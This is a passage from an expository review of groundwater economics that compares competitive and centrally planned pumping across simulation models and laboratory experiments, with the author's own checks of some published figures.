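The Californian models differ in more than their treatment of uncertainty, so comparing their results cannot isolate its effect. Merrill and Guilfoos isolate it by running their Kansas model both with and without random rain. They also let farms lose access to water gradually, which gives uncertainty a good chance to matter. They model the aquifer as an upside-down cone, so the area that farms can irrigate is proportional to the square of the water's height above the bottom. If that height falls by a fifth,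 36 percent of the irrigable land loses its supply.

Merrill and Guilfoos expected this loss of access to hurt more when rain was variable, especially if droughts lasted several years. But random rain raised the gain from planning by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even when dry years clustered together. The aquifer's shape mattered more. With the same storage and irrigation demand, planning was worth more over a wide, flat aquifer than over a deep, steep one.

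### Private shares of the stock

The Madera studies also examined whether farms could capture the gain without a central manager setting each farm's pumping. Each farm would receive tradable permits to part of the groundwater. Its private stock would fall when it pumped, rise with its share of each year's recharge, and change when it bought or sold permits. A farm that saved water would still own it the following year.

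Provencher (1993), in *A Private Property Rights Regime to Replenish a Groundwater Aquifer*, applied this arrangement to a water table that had already fallen below its best long-run level. Private stocks recovered about 95 percent of the gain that planning could provide, compared with about 80 percent in the 1994 model.

The permits remove the strategic externality by stopping neighbours from taking saved water. Part of the pumping-cost externality probably remains, because a farm still does not pay for the extra depth from which its neighbours must pump. Even so, a planner could add little. If full control raises income by 4–5 percent and private stocks achieve 80 percent of that gain, the difference is about 1 percent of income. With risk-neutral farms, a central authority would be the better choice only if its cost exceeded that of the permit system by less than this difference.

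California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014 requires local plans to control pumping, and many of the new local agencies are experimenting with trade in pumping rights. *A groundwater market model* (Cialenco and Ludkovski, 2025) describes such a market as a game with random recharge. Each year the regulator gives every farmer a fixed share of the recharge that has arrived. A farmer with a tenth of the rights would receive 50 acre-feet from a recharge of 500, and might use 30, sell 5 and bank the remaining 15 for a drier year.

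Trade helps in this model because farmers differ in how easily they can do without water. Walnut growers must irrigate their trees every year, whereas vegetable growers can leave a field unplanted. In a dry year, walnut growers would tend to buy water and vegetable growers would tend to sell it. Banking spreads the risk of dry years over time.

Cialenco and Ludkovski fully characterise the equilibrium for one year and give first results for longer games, but they do not measure the welfare loss relative to a planner. Their assumptions also remove much of what makes groundwater a commons, because farmers' profits do not depend on the depth of the water and nobody else can pump what a farmer has banked. The model can therefore help explain prices and saving once a regulator has divided and enforced the rights, but a district could not use it to estimate how much it would gain by introducing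 them.

### Whether competition wears down the buffer

Uncertainty would widen the welfare gap between competing users and a central planner if competition made groundwater less useful as a buffer. Zhang and Sato tested this with a model of factories that use both groundwater and the variable flow of the Cao'e River in Shaoxing, China.

"Competing Users and a Central Planner" measures stabilisation value as the loss users would suffer if they had to choose their pumping before seeing the month's river flow. This excludes average water use from the comparison, leaving only the benefit of adjusting to the river's flow. The paper reports 10,000 three-year simulations for groups of two to ten identical factories, run once with a planner and once with each factory acting for itself.

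| Number of factories | Stabilisation value with a planner (standard error) | Stabilisation value with separate users (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,617 (6.6) | $2,614 (9.1) |
| 5 | $1,045 (7.6) | $1,030 (26.8) |
| 10 | $521 (12.4) | $498 (49.6) |

Zhang and Sato conclude that competition reduces stabilisation value, and that the reduction grows with the number of users. They give two reasons. Heavier pumping lowers the stock and raises costs, which discourages users from adjusting to the river. It also leaves users with more water on average, so a shortfall hurts them less.

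The evidence for this reduction is weak. With ten factories, the difference between the regimes is $23, less than half the larger standard error. The value also follows almost entirely from the model's parameters. If groundwater offsets each change in the river supply, the saving over 36 months is 36 × 500 × 0.54²/*N*, where 500 measures the curvature of the benefit function, 0.54 is the standard deviation of the river supply and *N* is the number of factories. That comes to $2,624 for two factories and $525 for ten, whether or not a planner is in charge. Changes in pumping costs add only a few dollars. All the simulated values lie within about one standard error of these amounts, so the apparent reduction is probably sampling noise.

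Zhang and Sato's second finding is more secure. When ten factories act separately, the average benefit of adjusting to the river is nearly the same as under a planner, but it varies about four times as much between simulations. A run of dry months lowers the stock and raises the unit cost of pumping, and separate users pay that higher cost on a larger volume of water.

Zhang and Sato also tried two factories of unequal productivity. In the most unequal case, the stabilisation value was $3,166 for separate users and $2,616 for the planner. They attribute the higher value for separate users to non-cooperative behaviour rather than better protection against a low river. Two identical factories earn about $3.2 million over the three years in this model, so stabilisation accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of earnings. Zhang and Sato chose several parameters, including the initial stock,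 because they lacked local data. They do not report the total welfare loss from competition.

The calculation above agrees with *How Stable is the Stabilization Value of Groundwater?* (Msangi and Hejazi, 2022), which simulated increasingly uncooperative pumping for a Californian example. As long as overpumping only raised costs, it reduced groundwater's value as an extra source of water but not its stabilisation value. The stabilisation value fell once pumping limits kept users from taking as much as they needed in a dry period.

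Limits on how much water a well can deliver are common in practice, because a well yields less as the layer of water around it thins. Zhang and Sato cite work by Foster and colleagues on tomato farms in California's Central Valley, in which falling well yields reduced the protection that groundwater gave. Models in which pumps can always deliver more water at a higher price therefore omit the most plausible way for competition to destroy that protection.

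### The Kiti aquifer under random rain

Laukkanen and Koundouri's study of the Kiti aquifer, on the south coast of Cyprus, appears to contradict these modest estimates. It combines random recharge with strategic users and has the largest published gap. The aquifer covers 12 square kilometres and is nearly empty, with the water table at 3.45 metres, compared with 47.5 metres when full.

Sixty farms share the aquifer. Fifty-one use drip or sprinkler irrigation, and 10 percent of the water they pump returns to it. The other nine flood their fields or run water along furrows, and 40 percent of their water returns. Laukkanen and Koundouri fitted a gamma distribution to rainfall records from 1927 to 2003, which have a mean of 493 millimetres and a standard deviation of 110. They then solved numerically for the long-run outcome under each kind of behaviour.

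| Behaviour | Pumping per efficient farm (m³ a year) | Pumping per inefficient farm (m³ a year) | Mean water table (m) | Expected welfare (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 155,300 | 155,300 | 2.7 | 113.1 |
| Feedback | 115,100 | 117,500 | 3.3 | 113.1 |
| Planned | 98,300 | 260,400 | 41 | 1,071 |

With sixty farms, foresight makes almost no difference to the competitive result, while the planner refills most of the aquifer and obtains more than nine times as much welfare. The tenfold ratio that Laukkanen and Koundouri report comes from this comparison, but it is inconsistent with their own parameters.

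The printed cost of pumping a cubic metre is 0.3672 − 0.35*h* euros, where *h* is the height of the water table in metres. This is negative whenever the table is above 1.05 metres. At the planner's 41 metres it is −€13.98, so a farm in the model earns nearly €14 for every cubic metre it pumps, even before it uses the water.

To measure the effect of the negative pumping costs, I added up the yearly benefits at the published pumping rates and water levels. I assumed a discount factor of 0.9 because Laukkanen and Koundouri print none. The planned total comes to €1,074 million, almost exactly the published figure. Crops provide €45 million of it, and negative pumping costs provide the other €1,029 million, or 96 percent. The same calculation gives €104 million for myopic users, including €50 million from crops. For the feedback equilibrium it gives €131 million, including €76 million from crops,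 which is a looser match to the published total of €113.1 million. Without the negative costs, then, the planner's farms would earn less than the competing ones.

Negative costs also explain the planner's strange allocation. An inefficient farm returns more water to the aquifer, so the planner can pump more water there for the same loss of stock. Each inefficient farm receives 260,400 cubic metres, although its benefit from water peaks at about 96,900. Under the printed benefit function, that much water costs the farm about €243,000 a year in crop income, but the model credits the farm with €3.6 million for pumping.

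The competing farms also overwater. A farm that paid nothing for pumping would stop at 96,900 cubic metres, and average pumping exceeds this under every policy in the table. If all sixty farms pumped that amount, they would remove about 5.0 million cubic metres a year after return flow. This is less than the recharge of 5.9 million, because the model counts all the rain that falls on the area as recharge. With any pumping cost of zero or more, the aquifer would therefore fill up without a planner, and the model has a shortage only because farms are paid to pump.

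The table also contains a smaller error. Myopic pumping of 155,300 cubic metres per farm would remove far more water than recharge supplies, so the water table could not be stable at 2.7 metres. A figure of 115,300 would balance recharge almost exactly, which suggests a misprint. The lower figure would also bring the calculated welfare to €116 million, closer to the published total.

The tenfold gap is therefore unreliable, both as an estimate for Kiti and as evidence that random recharge makes competition more harmful. Even with correct costs, the model would be a poor test of randomness because its benefits are quadratic and its stock equation is linear, so certainty equivalence applies, apart from the limits imposed by an empty or full aquifer. Laukkanen and Koundouri also report no version with constant rain. The cost problem does not affect the earlier 409 percent estimate for Kiti,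 which came from a different cost function.

### A lasting fall in recharge

Droughts in Spain's Western La Mancha prompted the model in *Sharing a groundwater resource in a context of regime shifts* (Tidball, de Frutos and Erdlenbruch, 2015), in which recharge falls once, from 360 million cubic metres a year to a permanently lower level. The users know the date and size of the fall from the beginning, so the shock involves no uncertainty.

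Two identical users share an aquifer of 5,500 square kilometres and discount the future at 5 percent. The table compares the planner with the feedback equilibrium.

| Fall in recharge (million m³ a year) | Year of the fall | Planned value (€ million) | Feedback value (€ million) | Loss (€ million) | Loss as a share of planned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 150.5 | 110.9 | 39.6 | 26% |
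| 70 | 5 | 138.3 | 104.7 | 33.6 | 24% |
| 70 | 20 | 146.7 | 109.2 | 37.5 | 26% |
| 70 | 50 | 152.0 | 111.6 | 40.4 | 27% |
| 210 | 20 | 136.2 | 104.6 | 31.6 | 23% |

The welfare loss is largest when the fall in recharge is small or far in the future. Extrapolating to no fall suggests a loss of about €41 million, so the drought reduces the value of coordination. This is because the long-run user cost is proportional to recharge. When recharge is lower, users pump less water each year, so a deeper water table adds less to their total pumping costs.

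The loss is large because demand for water is assumed to be very sensitive to its cost. If water cost one cent more per cubic metre, the two users would pump 970 million cubic metres less a year, a reduction of nearly three times the original recharge. In the notation of the previous section, *m*/*ρ* is about 4.9, compared with 0.006 in the Pecos Basin.

Strong responses to the water level also increase the strategic externality. With a fall of 70 million cubic metres in year 20, the externality accounts for 62 percent of the loss (€23.1 million of €37.5 million), compared with about 6 percent in the first section's ten-farm example.

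Both the planner and the competing users respond to the coming fall in recharge by pumping more beforehand, which Tidball and colleagues call the impatience effect. When the fall in year 20 is 210 million cubic metres instead of 70 million, the planner pumps an extra 430 million cubic metres beforehand, while the competing users pump only 85 million more because they were already pumping so heavily.

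The timing of the loss may explain why farmers resist restrictions. If recharge falls in year 5, the competing users earn €21.4 million more than under the plan during the first five years, but €33.6 million less over the whole future. A farmer who expects to retire soon could reasonably prefer uncoordinated extraction.

In the 2015 model, the two users are alike. *Competition between different groundwater uses under water scarcity* (2021) extends the La Mancha game to irrigators and a town, which have different demands for water and sometimes different discount rates. A wider difference in discount rates reduced the loss from competition, while a wider difference in demand increased it. An estimate that assumes two average users can therefore be too high or too low.

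In all these games, recharge falls on the same date whatever the users do. Other shocks depend on their behaviour, as when pumping near a coast lets seawater into the wells. In *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, Tsur and Zemel (1994) studied an event that makes an aquifer useless and whose likelihood depends on extraction. They found that uncertainty about the event profoundly affected the best extraction plan. When such an event is possible, each farm's restraint would protect every other farm's whole supply, so competition could do much more damage than under ordinary variation in rainfall. However, they analysed only optimal extraction and did not estimate what competing users would lose.

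## Simulations that add distance between wells and damage to ecosystems

Most of the simulations so far treat an aquifer as a bathtub with one flat water table, but real groundwater seeps slowly through sand and gravel. Pumping lowers the water table most steeply beside the well, leaving a cone-shaped hollow that widens as long as the pump runs. In Coker (2013), *Go with the flow*, the economist Neha Khanna compares this hollow to the dip around the straw in a smoothie. Pumping therefore harms near neighbours more, and distant users less, than a bathtub model implies.

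### How far a well's effect reaches

Hydrologists calculate the hollow with a formula named after Theis, which applies to a level, uniform aquifer of unlimited extent:

drawdown = *Q*/(4π*T*) × *F*(*r*²*s*/(4*Tt*)).

Here *Q* is the volume the well pumps per day, *r* is the distance from the well, *t* is the number of days since pumping began, and *s* is the storativity. The transmissivity *T* measures how easily water flows sideways through the aquifer. The function *F* shrinks towards zero as the term in brackets grows, so the drawdown is small far from the well and soon after pumping starts. Where the hollows of several wells overlap, the drawdowns add up.

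The table applies the formula to a well that pumps 180 acre-feet at a steady rate over one year. Transmissivity is 7,700 square feet per day in both columns. The aquifer in the first column is confined, so water under pressure supplies the well. In the second, the well drains the pores of the rock, and the formula is only an approximation.

| Distance from the well | Drawdown, confined (*s* = 0.000086) | Drawdown, unconfined (*s* = 0.154) |
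|---|---|---|
| 250 feet | 3.1 feet | 1.4 feet |
| 2,300 feet | 2.1 feet | 0.5 feet |
| 1 mile | 1.7 feet | 0.2 feet |
| 35,000 feet (6.6 miles) | 0.9 feet | 0 |

Slow groundwater flow can raise or lower the welfare loss, depending on where the farms are and how far ahead they look. For the first section's ten farms, an extra 1,000 cubic metres of pumping costs the group $12 in the long run, of which the farm that pumps it bears $1.20. If each farm had its own tenth of the aquifer and no water moved between them, the same pumping would lower that farm's water table ten times as far but affect none of the others. The total cost would still be $12, but the farm would bear all of it, so farms that look ahead would not need a planner. Myopic farms would still ignore the $12, and the loss would come from short-sightedness rather than competition.

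Suppose instead that all ten farms are on a tenth of the land. Until water flows in from the rest of the aquifer, the extra pumping lowers the water table ten times as far under every farm and costs the group $6 a year instead of 60 cents. A bathtub model would leave out most of this cost because it spreads the fall in the water table over land where nobody pumps.

### Simulations with many wells

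Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman (2004), in *Measuring the gains from management of spatially heterogeneous resources*, put Theis's formula into an economic model. They took the demand curve and the 10 percent discount rate from Gisser and Sánchez's Pecos study and divided the demand among 25 randomly placed wells. With quadratic benefits, they could find how much each well pumps in all 70 periods by solving a system of 1,750 linear equations. They solved it for many layouts because the result for any single layout would mean little.

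When wells were 200 to 300 feet apart on average, planned and myopic welfare differed by 9 to 21 percent. At 30,000 to 40,000 feet, they differed by 1 to 6 percent. The ranges are wide because wells with the same average spacing may be evenly spread or clustered.

Brozović and colleagues also simulated users who consider how pumping will affect their own well in later years but ignore its effects on everyone else. This limited foresight recovers little of the loss when wells are close together but much when they are far apart. Farmers could therefore avoid part of the 1 to 6 percent loss without coordinating.

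Comparing these losses with the Pecos Basin's 0.004 percent is less informative than comparing them across well spacings, because the spatial model also assumes far less storage. Brozović and colleagues use the confined storativity in the table above and say it has no clear counterpart in a single-cell model. But Gisser and Sánchez's aquifer releases 135,000 acre-feet when its level falls by a foot. To do that with a storativity of 0.000086, it would have to cover about 1.6 billion acres, most of the contiguous United States. Dividing the Pecos demand among 25 wells also means that each initially pumps about 18,000 acre-feet a year, a hundred times as much as the well in the table. With so little storage and such large wells, even a bathtub model would show a much bigger loss than 0.004 percent.

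*Groundwater management* (Guilfoos, Pape and colleagues, 2013) isolates the effect of slow flow better. It models the aquifer of Kern County, California, both as 246 cells and as a single-cell bathtub. Planning raised welfare by 27 percent with 246 cells and by 13 percent with one, so slow flow accounts for about half of the gain. The 13 percent gain in the bathtub version still exceeds the maximum of 10 percent that Feinerman and Knapp found for the same county, so the two models must differ in other ways too. Individual farmers in *Groundwater management* gained between 7 and 39 percent, depending on their location and their demand for water.

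The gain was significantly smaller when all the farmers acted strategically, which makes sense if each bears a larger share of the damage from their own pumping. However, a single farmer had no incentive to act strategically while the others remained myopic. According to Coker, the same team found only small gains for an aquifer in Pecos, Texas. Guilfoos attributes such differences to demand, the placement of wells and how fast the water flows.

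A planner who exploits these local differences would have to set a separate limit for every well. *Efficiency of Viable Groundwater Management Policies* (Guilfoos, Khanna and Peterson, 2016) estimates what simpler rules could achieve in northwest Kansas. Its model has 8,457 cells and runs for 90 years at a discount rate of 3 percent. The best uniform tax is as high as 547 percent because farmers there respond very little to the cost of water. Even if the government returned all the revenue, the tax would raise total net benefits by only 1.02 percent.

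The median farmer loses under this tax, but some farmers gain more than 50 percent. The largest gains go to farms above thin parts of the aquifer, where wells would otherwise run dry. The best uniform quota cuts authorised pumping by just 2 percent and achieves almost nothing. Adding a water market to the tax can make the outcome worse, because water goes to the farms that value it most this year, and some of those sit above thin parts that then run dry sooner. Guilfoos and colleagues did not solve for the best possible plan, so the 1.02 percent is only the gain from the best uniform tax. The full loss from uncoordinated pumping is larger.

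### Wells that yield less as the aquifer thins

In these models, a falling water table mainly raises pumping costs until a well runs dry. But wells also yield less as the saturated layer thins, and a farmer with a weak well may be unable to irrigate the whole field during a hot week, when the crop needs water most. Brill and Burness's model of eastern New Mexico included the longer pumping time but not the damage to crops.

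Manning and Suter (2019), in *Production Externalities and the Gains from Management in a Spatially-Explicit Aquifer*, include that damage. In their model, a well that pumps *w* produces crops worth

(*aw* − ½*bw*²) × *x*<sup>*η*</sup>,

where *x* is the saturated thickness and *a* and *b* are constants. If *η* is 0.3, a 1 percent thinner aquifer reduces the crop's value by about 0.3 percent, even if the farmer applies the same amount of water. Three wells stand in a row, 2,297 feet apart, with parameters typical of Colorado's Republican River Basin. The discount rate is 5 percent and the horizon is 100 years. The table gives results for the middle well.

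| *η* | Present value if all three wells are myopic | Gain if only this well looks ahead | Gain if a planner manages all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $471,000 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | $419,000 | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | $330,000 | 6.7% | 26.9% |
| 1.5 | $284,000 | 12.5% | 53.6% |

The gains in the last column mostly reflect falling yields and the lack of foresight, and depend little on the distance between the wells. The three wells are almost identical, so under joint management or joint myopia their water levels stay close together and little water flows between them. The flow matters more when only one owner saves water. With *η* at 0.3, saving water at the middle well is worth about $7,500 to its owner and $11,300 to the two neighbours.

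That division is less certain than the joint gain. Manning and Suter give an area of 0.01 acres for the face through which water flows between cells, but a square cell of 130 acres with 200 feet of saturated rock would have a face of about 11 acres.

Manning and Suter estimated a realistic *η* from the output of a detailed model of 3,006 wells over 50 years. The average was about 0.05, which implies a gain of roughly 2 percent or less. For wells with 100 to 200 feet of saturated thickness, nearly 40 percent of the wells, *η* was about 0.3. Below 100 feet, *η* was low again because yields there are already poor and further thinning does little harm. Coordination may therefore be most valuable where the aquifer still looks healthy but is about to become too thin for full irrigation.

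Under the plan, the farms pump less water than they would under myopic pumping for about 75 years, but their profits are higher after less than 20. The estimated gains are probably somewhat too high, since the three farms cannot switch to dryland crops as the farms in Merrill and Guilfoos's Kansas model can. The three cells also exchange no water with the rest of the aquifer, whereas real neighbours would pump some of the water the farms saved.

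### Farmers who do not know how fast the water moves

A farmer who wants to save water needs to know how much of it will still be there next year. Saak and Peterson studied this problem with two identical farms and two irrigation seasons. Each farm starts with one unit of water and can pump only its own water during a season. Between seasons, water flows towards the farm that pumped more. For each extra unit a farm saves, a share *α* ends up under the neighbour. This share is zero if the farms are isolated and one half if the water levels out completely.

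For the planner, *α* does not matter. Identical farms should pump equal amounts, so no water flows between them. A competing farm expects to keep only 1 − *α* of what it saves, and pumps until

marginal benefit this season = *β*(1 − *α*) × marginal benefit of saved water next season.

If the farm does not know *α*, it uses the expected value. Better information makes some farms more cautious and others less so, and the effects may not cancel out.

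Suppose that *α* is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, there is no discounting, and a farm gets a benefit of *u*<sup>*γ*</sup> from pumping *u*. A lower *γ* means that farmers are more averse to an uneven supply. The planner always pumps half the water in each season. Saak and Peterson's equilibrium condition gives the following results.

| *γ* | First-season pumping, informed (average) | First-season pumping, uninformed | Welfare loss, informed | Welfare loss, uninformed |
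|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 64% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 81% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 95% | 3.3% | 4.5% |

When *γ* is 0.9, information reduces the loss. Uninformed farmers pump nearly all the water at once in case their neighbour gets it, while informed farmers on isolated land pump the efficient amount. When *γ* is 0.5, information more than doubles the loss. Uninformed farmers everywhere pump slightly too much, while informed farmers pump the right amount unless water flows freely between wells, in which case they race to pump 80 percent of it. Information increases the loss here because harm rises faster than excess pumping, so one large excess does more harm than two moderate ones.

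In the middle row, information slows pumping on average but still reduces welfare. Saak and Peterson find that this happens when *γ* is between about 0.62 and 0.86. Their simulations suggest that a model with fully informed farmers is about as likely to overstate the gain from planning as to understate it. A district that publishes maps of underground flow without limiting pumping could leave its farmers worse off.

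### Two plots in California

In *Spatial groundwater management*, Sears, Lim and Lawell (2019) compared a feedback equilibrium with coordinated pumping for California farms. Their model has two users, each with a 50-acre plot, and each user's pumping affects the other's extraction cost and available water. They calibrated the game to different crops and regions, and in later work estimated such models from farmers' actual choices. Kelley's *The Shape of Water* reports the deadweight losses in dollars for the two plots together.

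| Crop and conditions | Loss for both plots | Loss per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Alfalfa, moderate groundwater stock, normal rain | $93,000 | $930 |
| Alfalfa, moderate stock, high rain | $125,000 | $1,250 |
| Alfalfa, high stock, drought | $125,000 | $1,250 |
| Strawberries | Up to $812,226 | Up to $8,122 |
| Walnuts, avocados or oranges | None | None |

The alfalfa figures are for the Tulare Basin in the San Joaquin Valley, and the strawberry figures are for the Central Coast. The alfalfa results show that a large loss can occur without a drought, since high rain with a moderate stock gives the same loss figure as a drought with a high stock.

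The difference between crops is much larger. Each wasted unit of water costs more when the crop is valuable, and coordination was particularly beneficial when crop prices were high. The loss also depended on electricity prices, the regional climate and the cost of taking land out of production. This last factor may help explain the zeros for tree crops. While a strawberry grower can plant less next year, an orchard needs water every year, so a planner could shift little of its pumping from one year to another.

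These amounts are hard to compare with the percentages from other models because the annual value of a given sum depends on the period it covers. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a present value of $930 an acre is equivalent to about $47 a year forever or $120 a year for ten years. Sears told Kelley that the benefits for the whole Tulare Basin would be "orders of magnitude higher". They would certainly be larger, but multiplying the benefit per acre by the number of acres would give the wrong total, because each farm in the basin has many neighbours at different distances and may bear a smaller share of the damage it causes than a farm with a single neighbour.

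### Damage to rivers and wetlands

In all these models, a falling water table harms only the people who pump from the aquifer. But aquifers also feed springs, rivers and wetlands. In Spain's La Mancha region, pumping for irrigation has dried up 80 kilometres of the Upper Guadiana River and damaged the Tablas de Daimiel, a wetland national park.

Esteban and Albiac added ecosystem damage to the Gisser–Sánchez model as a fixed cost per cubic metre of aquifer depletion. They compared three regimes: myopic pumping, a plan based only on users' pumping costs, and a plan that also included ecosystem damage. The damage does not shrink as the aquifer gets larger, so a large aquifer no longer makes planned and myopic pumping nearly identical. In their application to two La Mancha aquifers, accounting for both pumping costs and ecosystem damage produced large gains.

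The ten farms from the first section illustrate the three regimes. In this example, each cubic metre of depletion does two cents' worth of damage to a wetland, which at a 5 percent discount rate equals a tenth of a cent a year for as long as the water is missing. The amounts in the table are present values in millions of dollars, and the totals come from unrounded figures.

| Regime | Final lift (m) | Farms' income | Damage to the wetland | Total |
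|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic pumping | 100 | 11.08 | 2.86 | 8.22 |
| Plan for the farms only | 88 | 11.87 | 1.78 | 10.08 |
| Plan for the farms and the wetland | 72 | 11.49 | 1.03 | 10.46 |

Including the wetland raises the loss from myopic pumping from $0.79 million to $2.24 million, or from 7 to 27 percent of the myopic total. The proportional increase is greater for the aquifer that is ten times as large, where the loss rises from 0.14 to 7.4 percent.

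Assuming a fixed cost per cubic metre is convenient but not very realistic. Esteban and Albiac note that an ecosystem may tolerate falling water levels for years and then collapse, and that it may not recover even if the water is restored. Most of the damage would then come from a small part of the depletion, and a planner would mainly try to keep the water above the level at which the ecosystem collapses.

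*Gisser-Sánchez revisited* (Bierkens, van Beek and Wanders, 2024) extends the comparison to the whole world and directly models the link between groundwater and rivers. A well near a river takes water that would otherwise feed the river, and may also pull river water into the ground. If pumping stays below the maximum rate at which an aquifer can obtain water in this way, the best pumping rate is constant. Above that limit, the aquifer runs down and the best rate changes over time.

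For places above the limit, Bierkens and colleagues compared depletion under competition with depletion under planning. The two are close almost everywhere if the planner ignores environmental harm. When the planner includes it, water levels fall noticeably less in many of the major depletion areas, and social welfare is higher.

The first of these results is compatible with the finding by Greaney and colleagues that users deplete between three fifths and four fifths of aquifers faster than is optimal. Excessive pumping can be very common and still cost the users little, and Greaney and colleagues put the average loss at only a few percent of the aquifers' value.

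It is debatable whether environmental harm belongs in a measure of the loss from competition between users. If one company bought all ten farms, competition would end, but the company would still have no reason to protect the wetland. It would choose the plan in the middle row and leave $1.78 million of damage. That damage falls on outsiders, so coordination among the farms would not remove it.

The two problems overlap. In the example, coordination among the farms alone reduces the wetland damage by $1.08 million, which is more than the farms gain. Switching to the plan that includes the wetland would cost the farms $0.38 million compared with their own best plan, so they might agree to the first step and oppose the second. A single percentage that combines both steps would hide this conflict.

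Rivers are a less clear case than wetlands. If pumping takes water from irrigators downstream, those irrigators are in effect users of the same stock, and a measure of the losses users impose on each other should include them. A model that treats inflow from a river as free recharge leaves out their losses.

### A charge on the water level

A separate limit for every well would be expensive to set and enforce, especially where wells have no meters. *Simple mechanisms for managing complex aquifers* (2014) offers an alternative for an aquifer with two connected cells. It models extraction as a game with a fixed final date and finds a simple linear scheme that makes the planned path of extraction a feedback equilibrium. The regulator only has to observe the state of the aquifer, such as the depth of the water, and not how much each user pumps.

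In the ten-farm bathtub example, a farm's nine neighbours pump 6.75 million cubic metres a year in the long run, so each extra metre of lift costs them a total of $6,750 a year. A regulator could charge every farm that amount for each metre by which the lift exceeds the planned 88 metres, and pay every farm the same amount for each metre by which it falls short. No money would change hands at the planned level. A farm that pumped an extra 1,000 cubic metres would then expect to pay charges with a present value of $10.80. Added to the $1.20 of user cost that the farm already bears, this makes up the full user cost of $12.

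The $6,750 charge is enough if the farms commit to fixed pumping paths. If they follow rules based on the water level, each farm expects its neighbours to pump part of whatever it saves, so the charge has to rise to about $8,800 a metre. It also has to be higher in the early years, when the neighbours pump more.

In a model with two cells, a metre of drawdown in one may do more harm than a metre in the other, and water that one user saves may reach the other only after a delay. A simulation using data from Andhra Pradesh, India, suggests that a regulator who ignores these physical and economic differences may cause a significant welfare loss.

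The scheme depends on users who look ahead, because a charge on next year's water level has no effect on a myopic farmer, who would respond only to a price on this year's pumping. Random recharge is another problem, because a dry year would lower the water table and raise every farm's bill just when its crops needed more water.

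## Laboratory experiments

Researchers can use laboratory experiments to test whether users look ahead, instead of assuming an answer as they must in a simulation. Paid subjects draw on an artificial stock, and the experimenter sets its costs, benefits and recharge. The experimenter can therefore calculate the planner's solution and the equilibrium exactly and compare them with what the subjects do. The usual measure is efficiency, the subjects' total earnings divided by the most they could have earned. An efficiency of 60 percent means a deadweight loss of 40 percent of the planner's value.

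### Ten users racing for cheap water

At Indiana University, Gardner and colleagues represented an aquifer as a supply of tokens. The first token cost one cent, and each token ordered raised the cost of the next by one cent, just as pumping becomes more expensive when the water table falls. Group members placed their orders at the same time and paid that round's average cost for each token. A subject who ordered *x* tokens in a round received 220*x* − 5*x*² cents. There was no recharge and no discounting.

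With ten users and ten rounds, the best plan is for everyone to order two tokens a round, which earns the group $219 after costs. Those 200 tokens cost $201 however quickly the group orders them, so a race reduces earnings only because each extra token a user orders in the same round brings in less. Before costs, a user gets $21.00 for ordering 14 tokens in one round but $29.40 for ordering two in each of seven rounds.

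In the feedback equilibrium, each user orders about 14 tokens in the first round, five in the second and two in the third, and efficiency is 59 percent. Myopic users would behave almost identically and reach 58 percent, so the two kinds of behavior are hard to distinguish in this experiment.

Gardner and colleagues based three treatments on the groundwater law of the American West. Under absolute ownership, landowners pump as they like. Prior appropriation protects the earliest pumpers, and states using this rule often close a basin to newcomers. Correlative rights give each landowner a share of the stock. The treatment with five users ran for twenty rounds, which kept the maximum at $219.

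| Treatment | Legal model | Equilibrium efficiency | Efficiency in each session | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten users, no limits | Absolute ownership (Texas) | 59% | 40%, 18%, 32% | 30% |
| Five users, no limits | Prior appropriation (twelve states) | 62% | 38%, 42%, 53% | 44% |
| Ten users, at most 25 tokens each over the whole game | Correlative rights (Nebraska, Oklahoma) | 59% | 57%, 59%, 45% | 54% |

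The last session in each row used subjects who had played before.

Without a quota, every group did worse than purely myopic users would have done, so competition cannot explain the whole loss. The first-round orders suggest that some subjects also ignored the cost of tokens. In the three sessions with ten users and no limits, nine of the thirty subjects ordered exactly 22 tokens, the amount at which the benefit function peaks and so what a user would order if tokens were free. In the first of those sessions, an order of 22 earned about $7 in that round. Given what the others ordered, an order of 14 would have earned nearly $11 and left cheaper tokens for the group later.

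The quota seems to have worked mainly by limiting such mistakes. In equilibrium, each person orders only 22 tokens over the whole game, so a limit of 25 leaves the predicted efficiency unchanged, yet average efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. Subjects with a quota still raced for the cheapest tokens, ordering an average of 125 in the first round, compared with 164 without limits and 20 under the best plan. Gardner and colleagues concluded that earlier economists had been too optimistic in expecting stock quotas to capture most of the water's scarcity value.

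Each treatment had only three sessions, so these comparisons are uncertain. All three quota sessions did better than all three sessions without limits, which would happen one time in twenty if quotas had no effect. The evidence for restricting entry is weaker because the results overlap.

### Costs that last beyond the round

Ordering tokens in the token game harms other users in the same round and everyone in later rounds. *An Experimental Study of Time-Independent and Time-Dependent Externalities in the Commons* (Herr, Gardner and Walker, 1997) separated these two effects. In some sessions, the cost of a token returned to its starting level after every round, so heavy orders did no lasting harm. In others, the cost kept rising across rounds, as in the groundwater game.

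*Appropriation Externalities in the Commons*, an earlier version of the study, predicts an equilibrium efficiency of 94 percent for two users and 79 percent for five when costs reset, and 76 percent for two users when costs carry over. In this last case, the best plan is for each user to order six tokens a round, but in equilibrium each orders about 34 in the first round and almost none by the seventh. If the two users are myopic, each first orders about 41 tokens, and efficiency falls to 67 percent.

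*A Survey on Dynamic Common Pool Resources* (Djiguemde, 2020) summarises the published results. When costs reset, individual orders were closer to the equilibrium than to the group optimum. When costs carried over, more subjects were myopic and earnings were significantly lower. The evidence for myopia is the pattern of individual orders rather than the lower earnings, since users playing the equilibrium strategy would also earn less. The earlier version even reported that pairs whose costs carried over came close to equilibrium efficiency on average, while groups whose costs reset fell well below it.

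A fishery experiment by Mason and Phillips, also from 1997, supports the same conclusion. According to Djiguemde's survey, groups of two to five firms cooperated more when a large catch raised only the current period's costs, and fished more aggressively when it also reduced the future stock.

### Separate wells

*Behavior in a Spatially Explicit Groundwater Resource* (Suter, Duke and colleagues, 2012) found that changing the geology of an aquifer affected users' myopia, so myopia is not simply a fixed habit. The 96 subjects each operated one well. They shared an aquifer in groups of six, except in a control treatment where each subject had their own. In one version of the shared aquifer, pumping lowered the water equally under all six wells. In two others, it lowered the water most at the user's own well, as in Theis's formula.

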